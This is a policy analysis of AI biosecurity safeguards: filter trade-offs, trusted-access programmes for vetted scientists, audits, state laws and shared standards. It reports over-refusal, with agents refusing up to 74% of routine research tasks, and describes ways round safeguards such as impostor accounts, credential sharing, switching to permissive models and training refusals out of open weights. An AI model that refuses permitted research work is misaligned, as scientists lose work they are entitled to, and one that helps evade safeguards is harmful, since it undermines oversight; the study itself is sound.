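Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best evidence against a fixed trade-off between refusing dangerous prompts and answering harmless ones. After Google added its filter, the model refused about 111 more dangerous prompts, while its score on the harmless ones changed by the equivalent of at most about three prompts.

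But Gemini started from a low level, and the first improvements may cause the fewest refusals of harmless prompts. Sonnet 4.6 refused about six more dangerous prompts than Opus 4.8, and at least 14 more harmless ones. Once a filter catches the obvious dangerous prompts, the rest may look so much like ordinary science that it can't block them without blocking harmless prompts too. These are different models from different companies, so the results don't show how the trade-off changes within one model, but the pattern fits SecureBio's description of the trade-off as "real but bounded".

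Both results are possible because a company can adjust an existing filter or build a better one. A typical filter scores each request and blocks those above a threshold. With any given filter, lowering the threshold blocks more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. A better filter separates the two groups more cleanly, so it can block more dangerous requests and fewer harmless ones. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the June shutdown stopped the reported cyber technique but flagged more routine coding. For its August biology update, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the classifier, consulted experts and retrained it on new examples, and the filter then intervened far less often.

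A company can also reduce false positives by changing what it permits. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before, partly because users may now search for software vulnerabilities. The policy change may be sensible, but the reduction doesn't show that the filter got better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. To show that, Anthropic would have to score the old and new filters on the same requests, using the same definition of harmless.

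### Why an accurate filter blocks mostly harmless requests

Even a filter with low error rates will mostly block harmless requests if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. (These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real share of dangerous requests.)

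| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 19,998 | 20,093 |
| Allowed | 5 | 979,902 | 979,907 |

The filter stops 95 dangerous requests and about 20,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 200 blocked requests is dangerous. If the company cut the false-positive rate to 0.2%, the filter would still block about 2,000 harmless requests, or 21 for every dangerous one. Half of the blocked requests would be dangerous only if the filter blocked about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

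The filter may still be worth having. Blocking about 210 harmless requests to stop one dangerous request is a good trade-off if the dangerous one could contribute to a catastrophe and blocking the others delays their users by a few minutes. The disruption is smaller still if a weaker model answers instead, as happens with Fable 5.

However, the 20,000 wrongly blocked requests won't be spread evenly among users. If half of them came from 1,000 biologists, each would be blocked ten times on average, while most other users would never notice the filter. The calculation also means that one block is very weak evidence against a user, so if a company suspended people after a single block, almost all of them would be innocent.

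Trusted access addresses this by moving the people most likely to be blocked into a separate group, where dangerous requests should be rarer. In the same example, the public filter lets through 5% of dangerous requests. If the company removed it for vetted scientists, all of their dangerous requests would get through, 20 times the public share. For the programme to be no riskier per request than the public service, its members would have to send dangerous requests at no more than a twentieth of the public rate, or one in 200,000 instead of one in 10,000. If monitoring stopped half of the dangerous projects in time, one in 100,000 would be enough.

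Recommendation 7 is based on the principle that vetting and monitoring together have to replace the protection that the company removes. This is harder in real programmes, because a trained scientist could do more with a dangerous answer than most members of the public could. Programmes can make it easier by removing only part of the filter.

### What blocked scientists lose

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their safeguards hinder legitimate research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a help page for select institutions that want a less restricted service, says the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Anthropic expected the launch version of Fable 5 to frustrate biologists. Even after the August update, the company said the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because requests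 about virology, toxicology and molecular design are still routed to Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic's results suggest that the loss could be substantial. It asked Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, to design proteins that bind to 12 targets. Outside laboratories found that nearly 50% of its designs worked, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic describes as typical in the field. Biologists who use Fable 5.1 don't get this ability, because their research requests go to an Opus model. Anthropic didn't report how well an Opus model does on the same targets, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much they lose.

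The best independent evidence is still BioSecBench-Refusal, where agents refused up to 74% of the routine research tasks. First-hand accounts provide much less evidence. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of safeguard interventions. This is useful evidence that over-refusal drives customers away, but it's a second-hand report about users in general and doesn't show how many biologists lost time or abandoned a project. A company could find out by asking users what they were trying to do when a filter stopped them, then having specialists review a sample of the answers.

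### The programmes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run

All three companies now offer vetted scientists some form of special access, but they differ in whom they admit and how much they disclose.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Organisations with a verifiable identity and a suitable research purpose | Vetted life science professionals, at first only in US organisations | Trusted partners, including researchers and governments |
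| What they get | Mainline models for biology, or the specialised GPT-Rosalind | Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research | Gemini and other models and agents |
| Records and monitoring | A named person at the customer oversees access and the customer reports misuse | Normally 30 days of traffic, with exceptions for some customers | Monitoring is one step of a four-step safety process |

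OpenAI publishes the most detailed terms. Applicants to Trusted Access for Biology Research must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and their purpose must fit their institution's mission. They must also have channels for reporting misconduct, review who has access, separate the duties of people with special privileges, and run background checks where appropriate. A named person must watch for insider threats and oversee use of the programme. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of suspecting misuse or unauthorised access.

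These terms are a clear example of compensating oversight, but they leave most of the work to the customer. They don't specify what OpenAI logs or how often it reviews a member's activity. They also don't specify which refusals OpenAI removes, so an applicant can't tell from them whether access would make a particular project possible.

OpenAI has a separate programme for GPT-Rosalind, its model for life science research. *Request access* describes a limited preview for eligible institutions, which OpenAI judges on principles such as beneficial use. At the launch in April, Axios reported that the model would go to selected enterprise customers that work on human health and have strong security and governance. The *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of the model for defensive work, such as tracking outbreaks and developing countermeasures.

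Anthropic runs the Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. It gives members Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and development, and leaves all other safeguards in place. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by late August 2026. Anthropic admitted only US organisations at first and said it was working with the government to include others.

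This is separate from Anthropic's general support for scientists. In August Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for researchers, and it offers up to $50,000 in credits per project. But recipients of the credits get no exemption from Anthropic's usage policy and no models that the public can't use, so a biologist who receives the full $50,000 could still have every virology question blocked.

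Google provides access through partnerships. Google DeepMind (2026) gives trusted partners access to its models and agents for preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks. According to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*, these partners include researchers designing vaccines, and the company has built more than 15 partnerships in a year. Google Cloud describes a separate programme for all 17 US National Laboratories, beginning with AI co-scientist, a system that helps researchers develop hypotheses. Partnerships let Google know its users well, but scientists outside them can't easily tell how to qualify.

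There is little evidence so far of how well any of these biology programmes work. The number of partnerships is evidence that Google is granting access, but not that its partners get useful answers or that Google would notice if one of them misused that access.

### Objections to trusted access

Access can spread beyond the people a company has checked. Marshall and colleagues list credential sharing and spoofing among the main obstacles to programmes of this kind. Students in a university laboratory may come and go every few months, and sharing a login is easier than filling in another form. Impostors can also get in. In the grant application case, the operator of the platform that gave users access to Claude regained access under new identities after Anthropic banned its accounts. Regular access reviews and a responsible person at each institution should reduce casual sharing. They do less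 to stop determined impostors, who have more reason to steal an account if it has fewer restrictions.

A harder problem is that an identity check can confirm that a scientist works at a real laboratory without revealing that they plan to misuse the results. Institutional oversight helps because colleagues can see experiments and orders for materials that an AI company can't. This oversight fails if the institution itself is the problem, as Anthropic suspected in the case of the military research institute.

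The best reply is to limit what even trusted users can access. BioTIER's risk sets do this by keeping the most dangerous topics closed even to verified scientists. Marshall and colleagues add that a programme could keep its restrictions on select agents for these scientists too. A dishonest member would then gain much less, and the company wouldn't have to judge anyone's intentions on the most dangerous subjects. Some legitimate scientists would still lose out, particularly those who study select agents.

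The programmes also favour large institutions in rich countries. A pharmaceutical company can easily appoint someone to monitor insider threats, but a laboratory with five people may not have anyone to spare. Anthropic's first version excluded foreign scientists, including those who work where dangerous outbreaks are most likely to start. Laboratories differ in how well they supervise dangerous work, so companies have good reason to check that supervision, but a scientist's country is a crude substitute for checking. A small laboratory could rely on a partner university's biosafety committee, if the committee agreed to take responsibility.

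Anthropic's cybersecurity programme offers a partial model for biology. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), individual researchers may qualify for its first tier if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities, but they can't currently join the second, which permits simulated attacks. Organisations that qualify for the second tier get first-tier access while they wait for a decision, which may take a few weeks. A biology programme could likewise accept a publication record as evidence and open lower-risk work during the review.

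Governments could give scientists another route to frontier models. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, and that Google DeepMind is looking to give it trusted access to frontier Gemini models. If outside scientists could work through such a lab, they wouldn't each need to persuade an AI company to give them access.

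Privacy is a serious concern because research requests can contain unpublished ideas, patient data or trade secrets. Monitoring works better when a company keeps more of this material, but keeping it reduces privacy. To address this, Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system lets customers keep their data in cloud storage that they control. Automated checks still look for misuse, but by default the customer does any human review. This protects trade secrets well but is weaker protection against a dishonest institution, which would be reviewing warnings about its own staff. For the riskiest biology work, an outside reviewer bound by confidentiality could examine serious warnings without giving the AI company the rest of the data.

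Finally, the companies decide who counts as a legitimate scientist, and some have their own interests in biology. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend a member at its sole discretion and without a refund, and its biology terms don't mention an appeal. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps up AI drug programme* reports that Anthropic runs its own physical laboratory and has said it intends to start drug programmes, though a spokesperson said the laboratory isn't specifically for drug discovery. An AI company that develops drugs could end up deciding whether a competitor gets its best model. There's no evidence that Anthropic has misused this position, but a rejected applicant would have no way to check whether it had.

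Companies need the power to suspend an account quickly, since waiting for a hearing could be dangerous, but their decisions don't have to be final. They could publish their criteria, give reasons for rejections and let someone outside the company hear appeals within a fixed number of days. SecureBio wants a national standard for access to replace separate decisions by each company. That would reduce the commercial conflict of interest, but a bad rule would shut a scientist out of every company's programme at once.

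### What a comparable report on access would contain

Anthropic's cybersecurity programme is again the closest existing example. Help Net Security reports results for Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out multi-step cyber operations. Anthropic ran ten challenges five times each, with the safeguards set as they would be for the public and for two of its access tiers.

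| Access | Trials blocked at some point | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The tiers made a large difference in the results. The results also separate the safeguards' effect from the model's limits, because filters can't have caused the 16 failures under Red Team Access. The 46 blocks under Defense Access aren't necessarily mistakes, since that tier doesn't cover simulated attacks. To find out whether Defense Access serves defenders well, Anthropic would also have to test ordinary defensive tasks.

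A biology version would be easy to produce, because BioTIER already divides its prompts by who should get an answer. A developer could run all 542 prompts once with its public safeguards and once with its trusted-access safeguards. If the trusted-access programme followed the recommendations of Marshall and colleagues in full, the model would refuse the 249 most dangerous prompts from verified scientists and answer the other 293, except perhaps those about select agents. Readers could see whether a company had given these scientists answers on dual-use topics without giving them answers on the most dangerous ones.

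Refusal rates wouldn't show who gets in or how well the oversight works, so a report would also need information about the programme itself:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Applications, approvals and rejections, by country and type of institution | Shows whether small or foreign laboratories are missing |
| Typical and longest waiting times | A six-month wait can be as bad as a rejection |
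| Topics opened and topics still blocked | Lets scientists judge whether joining would help |
| What the company logs, for how long, and who can read it | Lets applicants assess the risk to unpublished work |
| Warnings, investigations and suspensions | Shows whether anyone is watching |
| Appeals and how many succeeded | Shows how often the company got a decision wrong |

Companies should publish counts as well as rates. An approval rate of 90% could mean that a programme is generous, or that only famous universities applied. Similarly, a programme with no suspensions could have excellent vetting or no effective monitoring. To tell the two apart, a company could ask a few members to send agreed test requests, then publish how many its monitors noticed.

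In a small programme of, say, 12 members, readers might guess which laboratory was suspended if the company reported one suspension in a particular country. To reduce this risk, the company could combine countries into regions in the public version and give the full figures to an independent reviewer.

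## Who could set shared standards, and the case against them

GovAI can recommend that companies publish comparable results, but it can't make them. A working standard needs someone to write the rules and someone to run the tests. A bad result must also have consequences, or companies can ignore it. The table compares five ways to arrange this, though most real proposals combine several.

| Route | Who writes the rules | Who tests | What readers can compare | What follows a bad result |
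|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry agreement | The companies | The companies, or an evaluator they choose | Scores on the same tests | Bad publicity, perhaps lost customers |
| Standards bodies | Committees of companies, governments and researchers | Outside assessors | Whether a company meets a written specification | No certificate |
| Government institutes | Government scientists | The same scientists, usually by agreement with the company | Results, if the institute publishes them | Advice, unless another agency has power to act |
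| Independent auditors | Auditors, drawing on laws, standards and the company's own policies | The auditors | How well the evidence supports a company's claims | A critical report |
| Law | Legislators and regulators | Mostly the company itself | Whether the company did what it had to do | Fines |

### Agreement among the companies

The quickest option is for companies to agree on how to run the tests whose results they already publish. They don't yet agree even on how to run public tests. On the software engineering test SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI has reported scores on 477 of the 500 tasks, while Anthropic has used all 500 but averaged over 5 runs for some models and 25 for another. An agreement could fix the tasks, the tools and the number of runs. The companies could then retest their current and older models under those rules and sign a joint report.

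A more ambitious version would have an outside organisation run the tests. Each company would submit its model at least a week before release, and the evaluator would publish the results on launch day. A company that thought the standard setup handicapped its model could ask for a second run with its own tools, and readers would see both scores.

This proposal is modelled on Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Testing is voluntary, but carmakers take part because good ratings sell cars. At first they complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it a few months later. Euro NCAP has changed its tests many times since and doesn't treat ratings from different eras as comparable. An AI standard could be updated in the same way, with a version number on every score.

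The comparison with cars is weakest on incentives. Someone who buys a car with a good rating is protecting their own family. A business that buys an AI model gains little from its biological safeguards, which mostly protect strangers, and its work is disrupted when a filter wrongly blocks its staff. A good safety rating may therefore sell few AI models. AI models also face attackers who search for their weaknesses, unlike cars in a crash test, so a fixed rating would suit tests of plain requests better than tests of robustness.

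### Standards bodies and OpenAI's position

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* set out a plan that relies more on formal standards. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia will translate international standards into practical criteria, and third parties will check whether companies meet them. For example, if a standard told developers to assess foreseeable misuse, a specification could list the evidence an assessor should ask for.

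The main benefit is that other people could reuse the evidence. A hospital that builds a product on someone else's model could rely on an existing assessment instead of commissioning its own. OpenAI also wants a stronger CAISI in the United States and a network of national institutes that accept one another's trusted evidence, so developers wouldn't have to repeat the same test in every country.

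So far this is mostly a plan for building institutions. OpenAI doesn't propose a pass mark for biological safeguards or say what should happen to a model that fails. It is also one of the companies that Appia's criteria would apply to, which is a good reason for Appia to give evaluators and biosecurity experts a real say in them. That doesn't disqualify OpenAI, since developers know things about their systems that outsiders don't.

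Existing international standards offer little to adapt for frontier models. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the main AI risk standards, ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001, primarily address AI systems built for particular tasks. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI work, so a company could meet it even if none of its models did well on a safeguard test.

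### Government institutes and SecureBio's call for federal action

Government institutes are well placed to make results comparable because the same scientists can put the same questions to several companies' models, including questions too dangerous to publish. The institutes have also begun to agree on methods through the International Network's guidance. OpenAI says testing by CAISI and the UK's AISI led to improvements in its systems, including work on safeguards against biological misuse.

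Companies still largely determine what evaluators can do. In its essay on preparing for a dangerous biological model, SecureBio complains that access varies by developer, that companies often decide what outside evaluators may test, and that nobody has to act on the findings. SecureBio wants the US government to require an independent biological evaluation of any model the government buys or deploys. It also wants developers to be protected from some legal liability if they submit their models for testing and address the risks that evaluators find.

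Government purchasing would give companies that want federal contracts an incentive that ordinary customers don't. Liability protection would affect more companies but carries more risk. If the required test were too easy, a company could gain legal protection without making its model much safer, and people harmed by the model might lose the right to sue. It would make sense to settle the tests before offering the protection. SecureBio builds and runs such tests, so it would probably get more work if the government required them.

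Virginia is studying a milder version. According to SecureBio, a 2026 law directs a state commission to look at "independent verification organisations", expert bodies to which companies would voluntarily submit their systems. A company that met the benchmarks would earn a seal of approval. A seal is easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether a system passed narrowly or comfortably, and it would have to name the deployment it covers. SecureBio also leaves open who would have the authority to declare that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Anthropic and the government had no agreed procedure for this, among other things, when Fable 5 went offline.

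### Auditors and the AI Assurance Levels

An evaluator tests a model, while an auditor checks whether a company's claims about its models and practices are true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
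|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | The model through an API, with and without its classifiers, and some internal information | Abilities that take skilled elicitation, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | More of the model's internal signals, safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | Undisclosed systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
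| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, decisions and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The levels measure the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the company. An AAL-2 audit could find that a company's safeguards are poor, and readers should trust that finding more than the same finding from an AAL-1 audit. Each level permits different conclusions. An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence, during three weeks of API access, that a system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could report having reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release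 rules.

This would solve a real problem for readers, because two clean audits can look alike even if one took three weeks and the other eight months. But it wouldn't make the results comparable. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics instead of validating the ones a company has chosen. That protects auditors' independence, but two AAL-1 audits could use different private tests, so nobody could rank the models from the reports. Including a shared test in every audit, alongside whatever else the auditor chose, would fix this with little downside.

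Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought that auditors could already do AAL-1 work and that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 with some investment. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible for now. They call their cost estimates highly uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models. The listed authors don't necessarily agree with every claim.

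### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that a company can demonstrate compliance by signing the code of practice, which requires it to give its safety framework to the EU's AI Office. The code calls for rigorous evaluations with external validity, internal validity (the result doesn't come from a fault in the setup) and reproducibility (someone else could get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions).

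Of the legal texts discussed here, the code comes closest to regulating the quality of a test. But two companies could each run a valid, reproducible virology test and still get scores that nobody can compare, because the tests differ. Signatories also report in detail to the AI Office but not to the public, so regulators will be able to make comparisons that other readers can't.

American states have concentrated on making companies publish their own frameworks. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) summarises SB 53 as requiring large developers to describe how they have incorporated national and international standards. According to the legislative digest in Plural Policy's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, a developer need only describe how it "approaches" incorporating them. A company that had adopted no outside standard could do that truthfully.

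The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, begins with a finding that "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" are necessary, but it doesn't set a standard format. A large developer must publish a framework and, with each new frontier model, summarise its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The developer chooses the tests and thresholds. However, the act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules and consider further reporting requirements. That office could perhaps require every company to report the same fields, such as those in the STREAM standard by McCaslin and colleagues.

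Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It requires annual independent audits from 2028. Lawmakers had dropped similar provisions from the California and New York laws, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports. The engrossed bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets these conditions:

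- The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the findings.
- The auditor gets unredacted versions of the published documents and whatever else it reasonably needs, though the developer may insist on confidentiality and on-site review.
- The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.
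- The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor checks whether the company complies with the act, which mostly means having a framework and following it. The act doesn't require the auditor to test a model. A company that promises to attack its filters for 1,000 hours before each release and one that promises to test them "as appropriate" could both pass, though the second would pass more easily.

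That example is plausible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with a range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. It also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. The scores involve judgment and measure companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, but an Illinois auditor would work from those same written commitments.

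Fines could make this worse, because a cautious lawyer might remove specific promises from a company's framework to avoid them. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so the fine alone is a weak reason either to keep a promise or to avoid making one.

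Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together effectively create a national compliance standard. That is a fair description of the paperwork, but none of them makes test results comparable. Illinois requires machine-readable summaries, which would make it easier to collect results from many companies, but it doesn't specify common fields.

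The laws could still give force to a standard that somebody else wrote. All three require large developers to address national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If NIST or the industry adopted a common safeguard test, each company would have to explain publicly how it was addressing that test. In New York and Illinois, a materially false statement about following the framework could then lead to a fine.

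### When one permissive model is enough

The main security argument for a common minimum is that a user refused by one model can ask another. Marshall and colleagues used their BioTIER results to measure how much this matters, counting how many of the 398 dangerous prompts at least one model in a group would answer.

| Models available to the user | Dangerous prompts answered |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 379 (95.2%) |
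| DeepSeek-V3.1 and one other permissive model | 384 (96.5%) |
| Six models | 388 (97.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (July) | About 60% |

A user gains little by combining models, since five more models add only 2.3 percentage points to the share of prompts DeepSeek-V3.1 answers by itself. Cautious models tend to refuse nearly everything that permissive models refuse, plus more, so the problem is the single most permissive model. If every company except DeepSeek matched Claude's refusal rate, 95.2% of the prompts would still get an answer.

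The BioTIER result for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, partly supports the conclusion that open weights limit what any standard can achieve. But BioTIER doesn't score the quality of the answers. A strict company's refusal withholds only the difference between its own model's help and the best help available elsewhere. If its model is much more capable than any permissive one, refusing still withholds something valuable.

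That protection lasts only as long as the company's lead. Marshall and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. The estimate is for general ability, and the gap in biology could be larger or smaller. If the biology gap is similar, a common minimum for closed models would delay wide access to each new ability by a few months. That delay could be useful if defenders spent it preparing.

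Results from the four closed models support a common minimum more clearly. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 95% of the dangerous prompts in July, yet a user who could also try the other three models would get answers to about 60%. Opus 4.8 added nothing to that total, because each prompt it answered was also answered by at least one of the others. If all four refused 95% of the prompts, a user could get answers to between 5% and 20%, depending on how many of the same prompts the models answered. The companies control access to these models, so they could make that change.

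Open-weight models need a different rule because users can train the refusals out of them. A minimum standard for these models would have to limit what a modified copy can do. It would also need to cover Chinese developers, and the evaluators' group that NTI convened could help with that.

Current state law would not cover DeepSeek-V3.1, the model at the centre of this argument. New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token puts its training at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, around a thirtieth of the threshold.

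Uneven safeguards also give strict companies an excuse to relax theirs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry gradually weaken its standards. New York and Illinois rule out one version of this excuse. Their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion applies if the information is in a textbook, for example, but not if it is available only from another model such as DeepSeek.

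### Is it too early for a standard?

Ziosi and colleagues describe a field that lacks stable scientific consensus, where some new safety practices may even undermine established ways of managing risk. A standard written now could lock in a bad test, which companies would keep optimising for and regulators would keep accepting long after researchers had lost confidence in it.

This is a good argument against setting a pass mark for biological safeguards, because nobody knows what refusal rate or how many hours of resistance would be enough. It is a much weaker argument against common reporting. Scientists can agree that a company should state the model's reasoning setting and the number of test runs without agreeing on how dangerous the model is. Comparable reports would also help them reach that agreement, since researchers can't find out which tests predict anything if every company runs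 a different one.

Immature science explains only some of the gaps. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems that lack a scientific answer from those where people agree on the answer but haven't put it into practice. The scores for companies' frameworks suggest the second kind is common. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

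### Optimising for the score

When a score matters, people will work to raise the score itself. In 2012, for example, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American testing body, began crash tests that struck a narrow part of the car's front on the driver's side. Four years later it tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had done well on the driver's side, and only one did well again. Some carmakers had strengthened the side that the institute originally tested.

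The institute responded by rating the passenger side too. Drivers had also gained real protection, which may be harder to achieve with AI. A stronger car frame works in crashes that resemble the test, but a filter trained on 398 prompts may not catch a new one. An AI standard would therefore need hidden questions, which BioTIER has, and would need to replace them regularly.

### Shared blind spots

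Marshall and colleagues favour a common minimum standard but accept that uniform rules could leave every model with the same gap. If all companies worked from one list of dangerous topics, they would all miss whatever the list left out.

Separate lists are worse, though, when a user can switch models. Suppose four companies each write their own list, and each has an independent 20% chance of overlooking a given topic. The chance that at least one overlooks it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and the user needs only one such model. With a single list of the same quality, the chance is 20%. A common list would probably also be better than the average separate list, since more experts would check it.

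Separate lists do offer a way to discover mistakes. If Claude refuses a question that GPT-5.5 answers, someone can ask which company is right. Under a single list, both models might answer it and nobody would notice. The standard could keep this advantage by setting a minimum and leaving companies free to block more. Marshall and colleagues also recommend varied adversarial testing and regular revision. Even without a standard, models already share gaps, such as the BioTIER theme that most of them miss.

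### Whether large companies would gain

Established companies can afford expensive rules, and they often help write them. OpenAI helped found both Appia and the Frontier Model Forum. An AAL-2 audit that cost $1 million would take 0.2% of a company's revenue if it brought in $500 million, but 10% if it brought in $10 million. A new competitor might give up, leaving customers with fewer choices and the incumbents with less pressure to improve.

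The state laws deal with this by applying their heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. That protects small companies, but it also lets a small company with a very capable model avoid the audit, even though danger depends on the model's capabilities rather than the developer's revenue. It would be fairer to base the duty on capability and spread the cost, for instance by having a government institute run the shared tests free for small developers. The institute could run automated refusal tests for everyone, but someone would have to decide which small developers' models were capable enough to justify expert attacks.

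Evaluators also have an interest in what a standard requires. SecureBio and other evaluators wrote AEF-1 for their own work. A standard written only by evaluators might require more evaluation than the risk justifies, and one written only by developers might require too little. Publishing a standard's drafts, the objections to it and its writers' funding would let outsiders judge whose interests shaped it.

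### When companies disagree about the threat

One careful company may worry most about novices, and another may worry most about trained scientists working for a state. A single pass mark could be too strict for one company and too loose for the other.

The Frontier Model Forum considers companies' thresholds for novice attackers much alike, so companies probably disagree less about novices than it appears. Where they do differ, they can use the same measurements and still make their own decisions. For example, under GovAI's proposed safeguard levels, a company that cared only about novices could say so and ignore the ratings for other attackers.

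But it would have to say so openly, and companies rarely state how much risk they accept. Every company in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Until companies define those words, outsiders can't tell a legitimate difference in threat models from a lower standard of safety.
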